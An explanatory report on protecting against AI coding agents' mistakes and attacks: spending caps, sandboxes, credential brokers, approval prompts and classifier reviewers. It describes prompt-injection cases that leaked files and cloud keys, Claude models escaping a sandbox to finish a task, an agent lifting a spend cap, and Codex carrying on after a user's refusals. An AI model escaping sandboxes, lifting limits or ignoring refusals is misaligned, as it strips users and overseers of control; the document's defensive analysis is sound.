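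Deliberately running up a victim's bill is known as a denial-of-wallet attack. A malicious tool that the agent is already allowed to use can return plausible but bulky results. The harness keeps them in the agent's context, so the victim pays for them again with every later model call. The attacker needs no credentials and doesn't have to change the agent's task.

Across 243 runs with six families of models, the largest total input was 14,293 times the first input. That ratio overstates the problem because the tests opened with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. The worked example above has a more realistic first input, and its ratio is 540 without an attack. The dollar figures are more informative. Of 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than 10 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40, while no harmless session cost more than 2.5 cents. The live tests had caps on length and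 budget, so such an attack could cost more than $3.40.

### Budgets in the harness

A harness can check its budget before every model call. Zhang and colleagues built a set of such checks, which limit the size of each input, its growth, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed, under strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

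A fixed budget can also stop useful work. In a separate test of 24 long tasks, agents with a fixed limit of 10 cents completed 13, and the limit interrupted 9 others. In a second arrangement, agents started with 10 cents and received more, up to 16 cents in total, when the harness verified that they had reached a milestone. They completed 22 tasks with no interruptions, at an average cost of 11.3 cents instead of 9.9.

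This result is weaker evidence for flexible budgets than it seems. The study did not compare them with a fixed limit of 16 cents, so the agents may have done better simply because they had more money. The tasks also had milestones that a program could check. But an agent looking for an obscure bug may spend hours ruling out causes, and a harness could not easily distinguish that from making no progress.

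*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases in which agents ran over budget, from 21 software frameworks between 2023 and 2026. Another 47 entries describe missing budget features or borderline cases. The catalogue shows that the problem recurs in independently built projects but, like the other collections of public GitHub issues, it can't show how common the problem is. Two people classifying the entries agreed well on which were confirmed incidents, but only moderately on their causes.

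One cause of overspending is that sub-agents can spend the same budget at the same time. An agent with $10 left may start two sub-agents, each of which checks the balance, finds $10 and spends $8. Khan reproduced this kind of race in 30 trials, and spending passed the limit in all of them. It never did when a counter let only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and deduct from it. Khan's solution uses the programming language Rust to reject code that would let two sub-agents hold the same budget, but a four-line Python counter kept a single agent within its limit just as well.

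Counters on the developer's machine must estimate the cost of a call before making it, a weakness that better programming won't remove. Khan points out that some models produce hidden reasoning, which the vendor charges for but the usual limit on output length doesn't cover. An agent with a shell can also start a program that calls a model directly, bypassing the harness and its counter. The vendor receives both kinds of call and knows what it will charge for them, so a server can limit this particular risk better than the developer's machine can.

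### Which limits stop the spending

Cloud providers have long offered budgets that only send warnings, but in 2026 several added limits that stop use. According to the software company Torii, OpenAI restored hard limits for its API in July, and AWS added cost controls to a service for running agents in August. Google Cloud's version has the most detailed rules.

Google opened its spend caps to all customers as a public preview on 28 July. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says caps on AI services take effect within minutes. They can because Google estimates the cost from list prices instead of waiting for the final bill, which can take more than 24 hours. The estimate ignores discounts, so a customer with a large discount will reach the cap early.

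The caps have important gaps, which Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* sets out:

- They cover four services: two for using AI models and two for running code on demand. Virtual machines aren't among them.
- Each cap applies to one service in one project and runs for a calendar month. An agent can spend the whole month's amount in an afternoon.
- A cap pauses new requests, but resources that are already running continue to cost money.
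- The customer pays for whatever the agent spends before the cap takes effect.
- The cap lifts itself at the start of the next month. A loop that is still sending requests on the 31st can start spending again on the 1st.

For a capped service, the month's usage charges can reach at most the cap plus r × D, where D is now the delay in enforcing the cap. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for an earlier cap on Google's Gemini models, and mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a $500 cap could let through about $600. The cap still limits the loss, and it may be all that most developers need for token spending. Google Cloud also lets customers apply a project cap to coding tools such as Antigravity.

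Server-side limits on developer credentials would not have affected a scan like DN42's, which ran on virtual machines. The following controls differ mainly in whether they act before or after the spending.

| Control | What the provider does at the limit | How soon | Effect on a scan like DN42's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS budget alert | Sends a notice | After the billing data arrives, often many hours later | None until somebody acts |
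| AWS budget that applies a deny policy | Refuses new resources | The same | No more copies, but existing machines keep running |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses new use of the capped service | Within minutes for AI services | None, since caps don't cover virtual machines |
| Ban on large machine types | Refuses the request | Immediately | Stops the large machines, but not a crowd of small ones |
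| Quota on total processors | Refuses the request | Immediately | Stops large and small machines once they reach the total |

Quotas and bans don't need billing data, because the request itself specifies the type and number of machines. One copy of the DN42 arrangement needed 240 virtual processors. A quota of 16 would have blocked even the first of its large machines before it had cost anything. However, a developer who needs a large machine has to ask for an exception.

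All this assumes the agent can't change the limits. On Google Cloud, anyone with the right billing permission on a project can lift its cap. Once they lift it, the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. An agent that inherits a project owner's credentials might find that lifting the cap is the quickest way to get a paused service working.

### Spending that fits within the limits

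Suppose the company limits the laptop's cloud role to machines that cost at most $3 an hour in total. An agent that runs out of control for a day can then waste at most $72, so a repeat of DN42 is no longer a serious threat. But because the quota limits the spending rate r and not the duration D, one forgotten server at $3 an hour still costs $2,160 over a 30-day month, nearly as much as the Azure database cost in six months.

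The company can also limit D without judging what is useful, by having the provider switch off anything in a development account after seven days unless a person renews it. That would have reduced the Azure loss from $2,400 to about $90. The rule would also switch off things that people need but forgot to renew, which is tolerable for a test database but not for a production one.

A provider can therefore prevent ruinous spending by capping how fast an agent spends, how much it spends in a month and how long its purchases last. It can't prevent waste below those caps, because it doesn't know whether a developer needs the server, the twentieth test run or the fiftieth model call. Tighter caps reduce this waste but interrupt useful work more often, as the 10-cent budget did. To find the remaining waste, someone usually has to read through a modest bill and ask what each item is for.

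## What a sandbox stops and what passes through it

Spending caps, like all server-side limits, apply only once a request has left the laptop. A sandbox applies earlier, by restricting which files and network addresses the agent's processes can reach, so it can protect a photograph stored only on the laptop. It also works however the model behaves. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement.

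### Files and network

File isolation limits which files the agent's commands can read and change, and network isolation limits which computers they can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both, because each leaves a hole that the other closes.

Suppose a sandbox isolates only files, letting commands read the whole disk but write only in the project folder. The agent can't delete the developer's photographs, but it can read an SSH key (a file used to log in to other machines) and upload it anywhere. If the sandbox isolates only the network, the agent can't upload the key directly, but it can add a line to the startup file that every new terminal runs. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

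NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory against prompt injection: limits on network destinations, a block on writes outside the project folder, and a block on writes to configuration files anywhere. The last control applies even inside the project folder because some configuration files there contain commands that the harness or the editor runs outside the sandbox.

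A sandboxed command can send any file it can read to any destination it can contact. The sandbox checks file access and network access separately and, unlike data-flow tracking, doesn't follow data from files to destinations. Allowing access to fewer files or destinations reduces the possible leaks.

### Running a command under operating-system rules

On Linux, several coding agents use a small program called Bubblewrap. A simplified command for running a project's tests looks like this:

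`bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop --unshare-net -- npm test`

1. The harness starts Bubblewrap and passes it the test command, instead of running the tests directly.
2. Bubblewrap asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, for a private view of the machine, known as a namespace. The first option puts the laptop's whole disk into that view as read-only.
3. The second option makes the project folder writable.
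4. The third option leaves the view without a network connection.
5. Bubblewrap starts the tests. If a test tries to delete a photograph, the kernel returns an error. The kernel applies the same rules to every program that the tests start.

The kernel checks what a program does, so an agent that replaces rm with a line of Python gets the same error. If the tests need the network, the harness can run a proxy outside the sandbox and open a single channel to it. Many agents also use seccomp, a Linux filter that blocks selected system calls.

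Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts access without creating a private view. A process gives the kernel a list of the folders it will use, gives up access to everything else, and then starts the command. Neither the command nor the programs it starts can regain that access. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor reports whether it is using Landlock or has fallen back to Bubblewrap. On a Mac, the harness writes a profile of permitted files and connections, and the system's Seatbelt framework enforces it. OpenAI built its own sandbox for Windows because Windows had no suitable equivalent.

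### Containers and small virtual machines

These rules start with the developer's real disk and take access away. A container starts with a separate set of files, usually a minimal copy of Linux and some tools, and adds only the folders the developer chooses to share. The agent therefore can't find a token that the developer has forgotten about in the home directory.

A container still uses the laptop's kernel. *Tracekit Box* avoids this with a micro-VM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a micro-VM sandbox for Macs, notes that Amazon uses micro-VMs to run code it doesn't trust.

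| Arrangement | Files the agent can find | Kernel | What could let it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The laptop's own, except those the rules hide | The laptop's | A kernel flaw, or a path that the rules should have covered |
| Container | The container's own, plus shared folders | The laptop's | A kernel flaw, or a shared folder that gives too much access |
| Micro-VM | The machine's own, plus shared folders | Its own | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, or too much sharing |

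*Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) describes a full virtual machine that shares no folders with the host. *SideKernel* rates containers as weaker than micro-VMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since that depends on the attack.

The differences matter less for accidents, because any of the three can stop a command that deletes the wrong folder, provided the developer hasn't made that folder writable. A stronger boundary helps against attackers and models that look for a way around an obstacle. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Sandboxes can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers found one in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product.

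### What an allowed destination permits

Few developers can work without a network, because builds download libraries and tests call other services. With an egress allowlist, the proxy outside the sandbox refuses requests to any address not on the list.

An allowlist controls where data goes, but an allowed site may offer many functions besides the one the developer wanted. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, couldn't run without contacting Anthropic's servers, so they were on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to an allowed address.

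Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because it gives the agent access to every function at that address. The company added a second proxy that passes requests to its servers only if they carry the session's own token. It put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. The repair therefore needed information available only on the user's machine.

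### Credential brokers

An agent needs credentials to do its work, but any secret inside the sandbox can leak to an allowed destination. A credential broker is a separate process that holds the secret and attaches it to approved requests, so the agent can use a credential without having it. To fetch a bug report from a code host, for example, the agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent's command sends a request with a meaningless placeholder where the token should be.
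2. The broker, running outside the sandbox, intercepts the request and checks that it is going to the code host.
3. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
4. The code host checks the token and replies as usual.

The broker in *Tracekit Box* (2026) adds a secret only to requests for exact addresses, and only in one part of the request. It also removes the secret from replies, in case the service repeats it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) says the sandbox must also have no cloud identity of its own, since the agent could use that instead of the broker's credentials.

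Claude Code's sandbox has a built-in broker that developers have to configure. The proxy must decrypt a request before it can insert a secret, and Anthropic still labels that feature experimental. On Linux, the agent's commands can read a copy of a credential file that has a placeholder in place of the secret. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks the file instead, so programs that use it to log in stop working.

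### Terok

Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, combine these parts in Terok, an open-source program. They first expected a container alone to be enough. Terok now has four safeguards: a container, an egress firewall, a credential vault (their name for the broker) and a Git gateway. The gateway is a copy of the project's repository that stands between the agent and the code host.

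If the developer on the example laptop asked for a repair to the billing code, Terok would handle it as follows:

1. Terok copies the company's repository into a new gateway repository for this task, using a key that stays in the vault.
2. It starts a container, in which the agent can install software and run commands without asking. A micro-VM is available as an experimental option.
3. When the agent tries to download a library, the firewall checks the task's allowlist. It blocks unlisted destinations by default and shows the developer a desktop notification where they can allow or deny the connection.
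4. When the agent calls its model, the vault attaches the key for the model vendor.
5. The agent pushes its commits to the gateway. The developer reviews the result and decides which commits to send to the code host.

The gateway addresses some harms that a plain sandbox misses. If the agent overwrites a branch or pushes a faulty repair, the change affects only the gateway until the developer forwards it. The developer reviews one finished result instead of dozens of small steps, but Vyskočil and colleagues admit that covert malicious code would be hard to spot.

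The Terok paper assumes that the laptop, its kernel and the container software are sound. It also excludes threats from the model's vendor, which receives whatever the agent reads and could send the agent harmful commands. The paper explains the design but doesn't test it against attacks or accidents, so the case for Terok rests on the reasoning behind the design.

### What a broker cannot refuse

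A broker protects a secret from theft, but the agent can still ask it to make a permitted request that does harm. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a broker for agents in healthcare, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the broker, though not to the keys. The broker is still an improvement, because the attacker can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere later.

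In the PocketOS deletion, the agent would not have found the company's Railway token in a stray file if a broker had held it. But a broker set up to attach the token to any request to Railway would have attached it to the deletion request too.

A broker can apply its own rules to prevent this. Its rules can be stricter than the service's because it can distinguish requests that come from the agent's sandbox, while the service may have only the developer's token to go by. For instance, the proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions also checks that the agent is pushing to the branch set for the session. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that offers the agent narrowly defined actions instead of general access to a service. At PocketOS, such a broker could have offered the agent only an "add a web domain" action.

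Limiting an agent to narrow actions reduces the harm from excessive permissions, but the agent can still cause harm with the actions it is allowed. For example, a broker that can start a server for the developer's task can also start one that nobody needs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's keys in hardware and asking a person to approve individual actions. The approval step could catch some of the remaining mistakes if the person notices them.

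### The example laptop inside a sandbox

Suppose the developer now runs the agent in a container with only the project folder shared and writable. The allowlist contains the company's code host, database and cloud provider, a site for downloading libraries, and the model vendor. A broker holds only the three work credentials. This setup is probably stricter than what most developers have.

| Harm | What the sandbox stops | What passes through |
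|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Uploads to unlisted addresses, and use of logins left outside the container | Customer records in a commit or a message to an allowed service |
| Damage to local files | Changes to photographs, tax papers and other projects | Deletion or corruption of files in the project folder |
| Permitted actions | Nothing that the task requires | A faulty repair, or a harmful change to cloud settings |
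| Spending | Use of the laptop's processor and memory beyond the container's limits | Cloud servers, build minutes and model calls |

The sandbox helps most with personal files, which server-side limits do not protect. Inside this container, the command that wiped a home directory in December 2025 would have wiped the container's home directory, which the developer can recreate, rather than the developer's own. It would still have deleted the three project folders it named, with any uncommitted work in them, so backups and staged changes remain necessary.

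Whether the sandbox stops a leak depends on the route the data takes. The agent in this container couldn't publish screenshots from the developer's personal account, as happened in PixelLeak, because the broker has no personal GitHub login. But it could put a customer's address in a test file and push the file to the company's code host, where engineers with no right to see the address could read it. Isolation also doesn't change what the harness sends to the model's vendor, as Anthropic points out.

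The sandbox doesn't improve the agent's work. The agent can still edit the billing code, and the broker attaches the token when the agent pushes the result. If the developer later builds or runs the project in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

The container doesn't limit remote spending either. The agent can request a server from the cloud provider through the broker, and that server runs in a data centre where the container's limits don't apply. The broker could cap the number of these requests, but a quota at the cloud provider is more reliable because it also covers requests that bypass the broker.

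### Defaults in current products

These protections depend on settings, and the main products start with different ones. Documentation from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor, Anthropic and Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the following defaults for commands that the agent runs:

| Product | Sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | Network access |
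|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders, but not Git's history | Off |
| Cursor | Yes, for commands that can work inside it | Project and temporary folders, except some settings files | Almost 100 listed domains |
| Zed | Yes, since release 1.14 | Project folders, but not Git's history | Off |
| Claude Code | No | Once switched on: project and temporary folders, except some settings files | Once switched on: none until someone or something approves a domain |

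Cursor and Claude Code protect files much better against changes than against being read. By default, a sandboxed command in either product can read most of the disk, including many credential files, so preventing a leak depends on the network rules. Cursor's rules allow access to github.com and gitlab.com by default, and strangers also keep repositories there. In October 2026, Cursor added an option to require approval before the agent reads files outside the project.

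The sandbox may also cover less than a developer expects. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools or any add-on servers. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without one unless the developer has changed a setting. A developer who wants everything inside one boundary has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

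*Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents in July and found that some had no operating-system sandbox. Mistral Vibe had no sandboxing, and OpenCode relied on permission rules. Gemini CLI combined a sandbox policy with a filter that removes environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN or SECRET. The filter also recognises GitHub tokens by their form, but it could miss other kinds of secret stored under names without such words.

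### Anthropic's results

Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer need individual approval. This is good evidence that a sandbox makes an agent more convenient to use. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents, although developers may read the remaining prompts more carefully.

An internal exercise in February 2026 shows what can happen without a sandbox. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but told the agent to send the employee's cloud keys to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of those runs. The request came from the agent's own user, so there was little to mark it as suspicious.

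Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have worked. The design argument is convincing, but the company doesn't report repeating the exercise with those limits in place. The settings would also matter. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read cloud keys unless the developer blocks access, and in its ordinary interactive modes it asks before connecting to an unknown address. The employee had already trusted the prompt and might well have approved the connection, whereas a strict allowlist would have refused it without asking.

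### When the sandbox blocks the work

Many developers object that sandboxes stop legitimate builds and tests, and Anthropic's documentation supports them. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients can't connect even to an allowed address. On a Mac, Git can't connect over SSH. Repairing a billing fault on a Mac might require a database query, a test in a Docker container and a push over SSH, and all three would fail.

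When a program fails inside the sandbox, the usual workaround is to exempt it, so that it runs with the developer's full access. A broad exemption can undo much of the protection. For example, an agent that can run any Docker command can start a container with read and write access to the developer's home directory.

Cursor users have complained about a related problem. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user reported that Cursor asked for approval to contact apache.org, which was on its default list. A reply confirmed this and explained that the list controlled connections but not approval prompts. In *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, another user objected that Cursor now ignored the list of pre-approved commands when the sandbox was on. The user called the change "a huge step back" and said an agent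 could still make a mess of a local Git branch without network access. These posts explain why people might turn a sandbox off, but they don't show how many do.

If a build fails because the sandbox blocks a folder or network address it needs, a developer can allow access to just that folder or address and keep the command in the sandbox. This smaller exception works for many builds, but not for programs that are incompatible with the sandbox.

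A virtual machine often works better for those programs. Docker's version includes a separate copy of Docker, so the agent can start containers without controlling those on the laptop. By default, Docker runs Cursor in it without approval prompts and keeps login credentials on the host. The agent can then use ordinary tools as usual, so there is less reason to turn the protection off.

Network access is harder to allow safely. *Coding Agents in KVM* keeps the internet on by default so that agents can download software and data. This setup protects the laptop's files but leaves leaks largely uncontrolled. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex has two phases. The setup phase can use the network and the configured secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the developer enables internet access. This works when the project's dependencies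 are known in advance, but not when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another library.

A company can also make the sandbox compulsory. In Claude Code, administrators can require it, prevent the tool from starting without it, and stop the agent from retrying failed commands outside it. Frustrated developers then can't turn it off, but builds it blocks still fail. Administrators have to add the exceptions those builds need, or developers may move to a tool the company doesn't control.

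Some companies complain instead that a virtual machine hides too much. Anthropic's corporate customers found that their security monitoring software couldn't see what Cowork was doing inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs, but these arrive too late to stop a leak, though they can help explain it.

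## What human approval stops and what it costs

A human gate holds an action until a person approves it. A developer reviewing a payment can compare it with the amount they intended, which sandboxes and permission rules can't do.

What a gate can stop depends on what waits, who approves it and what the approver sees.

| Gate | What waits | Who approves | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
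| Local prompt | One command or tool call, before it runs | The developer, on the same machine | Usually the text of the command |
| Review of staged changes | A batch of finished changes, before they reach the real files or the shared code | The developer or a colleague | The lines and files that changed |
| Server-side approval | One request, after it has reached the service | Someone whose login is not on the agent's machine | The request, and what the service knows about its target |

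Local approval prompts are the easiest safeguard to set up, but also the easiest to undermine. The harness enforces them, so the developer can turn them off in its settings. The person answering them is also usually the one who most wants the task finished.

An agent's changes can be staged in a separate copy, as in YoloFS, or in a pull request, so the reviewer can judge the result instead of guessing it from a command. But an email, a payment or a request for a server can't be staged this way, because it takes effect somewhere else as soon as the agent sends it.

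Server-side approval could have prevented the PocketOS deletion if Railway had held the request until Crane answered it from a phone. Such approval covers only the services that offer it.

Human approval tends to come later as agents gain autonomy. Jha and colleagues distinguish agents whose developers approve individual commands from more autonomous ones whose developers approve only a finished result, such as a pull request or a deployed app. Later approval interrupts developers less, but a flaw can reach shared systems before anybody has checked it.

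### What a command leaves out

Suppose the agent on the example laptop asks to run `cargo build`, the usual command for building a Rust program. Besides compiling the developer's own code, this command compiles and runs a build script from any library that includes one, and the developer may never have opened that library. Unless a sandbox prevents it, the script can do anything the developer's account can do, but the prompt shows only "cargo build".

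Reading the approval prompt more carefully wouldn't help, and refusing it would stop the work. Zhong and colleagues give the similar example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. A developer who approves such a command agrees to a build without knowing what else it will do.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that this format gives the approver the least information. Prompts about file edits are more informative because they often include a diff, a list of the changed lines.

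A list of a command's effects would give the approver better evidence than the command itself. In the junction case from September, a prompt showing the command would have named only the old mirror folder, but one showing the effects would have listed thousands of live files. The harness can't work out that list from the command's text, so it has to run the command on a copy first or stop the program when it touches a file.

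*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to a particular effect. Agents completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo jobs with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per job. The approvers were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond, but it suggests that more precise prompts need not be frequent.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a developer who read every word would also approve nearly all of them, and these rates therefore don't prove that anyone was careless.

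A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which comes close to approving everything.

To test attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session and replaced one of their approval prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue.

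The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, but they also knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing prompts with its own automated reviewer. Even if real developers caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

Surveys from 2026 are consistent with this, though they rely on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of using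 an agent to work faster. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a smaller study, 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

People who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions more carefully than others do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and changes to production settings without close review.

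Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A company shouldn't expect another warning email to make developers much more careful, though the gap doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes them careless.

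Asking for approval less often may not be enough to stop people from approving actions they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to decide on all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the seven. Another group saw only ten actions, including all seven, after a model had screened out the rest. That group approved 46.1% of the seven.

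A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some participants may have welcomed these actions, which were plausible and sometimes helpful. Still, the experiment shows that a screening model can flag the right actions and a person can still approve them.

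### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode delegates most approvals to a second model, called a classifier. Read-only tools and edits to project files don't need its approval. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve.

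The classifier first runs a quick check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check that reviews the flagged actions and clears most of the false alarms. If it refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the developer for approval.

A reviewer can block harmless actions or miss dangerous ones, and reducing one error usually increases the other. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. Adding the slower check cut wrongly blocked calls to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

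Later tests produced very different rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks involving running servers and deployments.

| What the test used | Number of cases | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
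|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% | Not measured |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's request | 52 | Not measured | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Not measured | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | Not measured | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | Not stated | Not measured | 7% |
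| Ambiguous server and deployment tasks | 128 | Not measured | 81% |

The classifier therefore does well when the command itself is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could easily be 10% or 30%.

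Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But a model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work could explain part of the gap.

In a separate evaluation of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without it. OpenAI's Codex with its automated reviewer, Auto-review, let through 5.83% of attacks, although OpenAI has since updated it.

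Commands permitted inside the sandbox run without auto-review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI reports that when the reviewer refuses a request, the agent finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. This saves the developer an interruption, but a person who refuses a command may want to rule out the whole approach, not just that command. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex. It then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

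Automated review is now normal for many developers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that auto mode is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Aegis OS

Another way to reduce prompts is to let the agent work where its mistakes don't count yet. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, proposes a system that does this for whole tasks:

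1. Aegis OS makes a private copy of the project. On a Mac, the copy shares the disk space of unchanged files, so copying 1,000 files takes about 6 milliseconds.
2. The agent edits, builds and tests inside the copy without any prompts. A sandbox keeps it away from other files, and a proxy outside holds the secrets.
3. When the agent has finished, it asks to commit its changes to the real project. Aegis OS merges them with anything that has changed there in the meantime and can run a test first.
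4. A person approves the commit, or grants a lease that approves further commits for a set time, such as an hour. Build scripts and other files that run automatically need a separate approval even during a lease.

Zhao applied different approval rules to 28,087 tool calls from 52 recorded sessions. Asking before every change would have interrupted the developer on 53.31% of calls. Approving project edits and common commands in advance would have lowered this to 28.54%. The rate couldn't go much lower because 39% of the shell commands chained several steps or contained a short program, and a list of approved commands can't safely cover those.

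Isolation with an approval for each commit reduced prompts to 4.97% of calls, and Aegis OS with leases reduced them to 1.12%. Isolation's smaller reduction is the better one because it removes prompts about actions that can't do harm yet, while a lease also removes some of the reviews meant to replace those prompts.

None of 80 test attacks succeeded against Aegis OS, while 68 succeeded against an imitation of current coding agents' sandboxes with network access on. Zhao wrote the attacks to match the protections in Aegis OS, so the result shows little more than that those protections work as designed. The recorded sessions came from one organisation, and Zhao estimated the time saved by assuming five seconds per prompt, without timing anyone.

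The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody measured whether people notice a bad change in the final review. One large review can be harder than many small ones. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Anthropic's figures give some reason for optimism, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, although many may have rejected them over taste rather than safety.

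### The four harms at the gate

Developers seem to review an agent's access to secrets more closely than the steps that could send those secrets out. Wu and colleagues found that 21% of developers often approved access to secrets without close review, while 36% did so for internet access and outside tools. Requiring approval for an ordinary database read does little to prevent a leak, because the developer has no more information than the database about where the records will end up.

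Publishing is a much better moment to ask for approval. In the PixelLeak cases, a prompt before the agent created a public repository would have come in time to prevent the leak, and a developer can understand the word "public" at a glance. A customer's address in a test file is harder to catch because the push containing it looks like any other.

For local files, an approval prompt helps when the command shows what it will damage. The command that erased a home directory in December 2025 showed this only in its last two characters. A staged review would have listed the photographs among the deletions. Among Salerno's respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully.

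Human approval can help most with permitted actions, because the person knows what they asked for. They can reject a payment of the wrong amount if the prompt shows the amount and the payee. The bank should hold the payment and ask the person to approve it through a separate login. A colleague needs to read the diff to catch a faulty repair, such as disabling the validation code.

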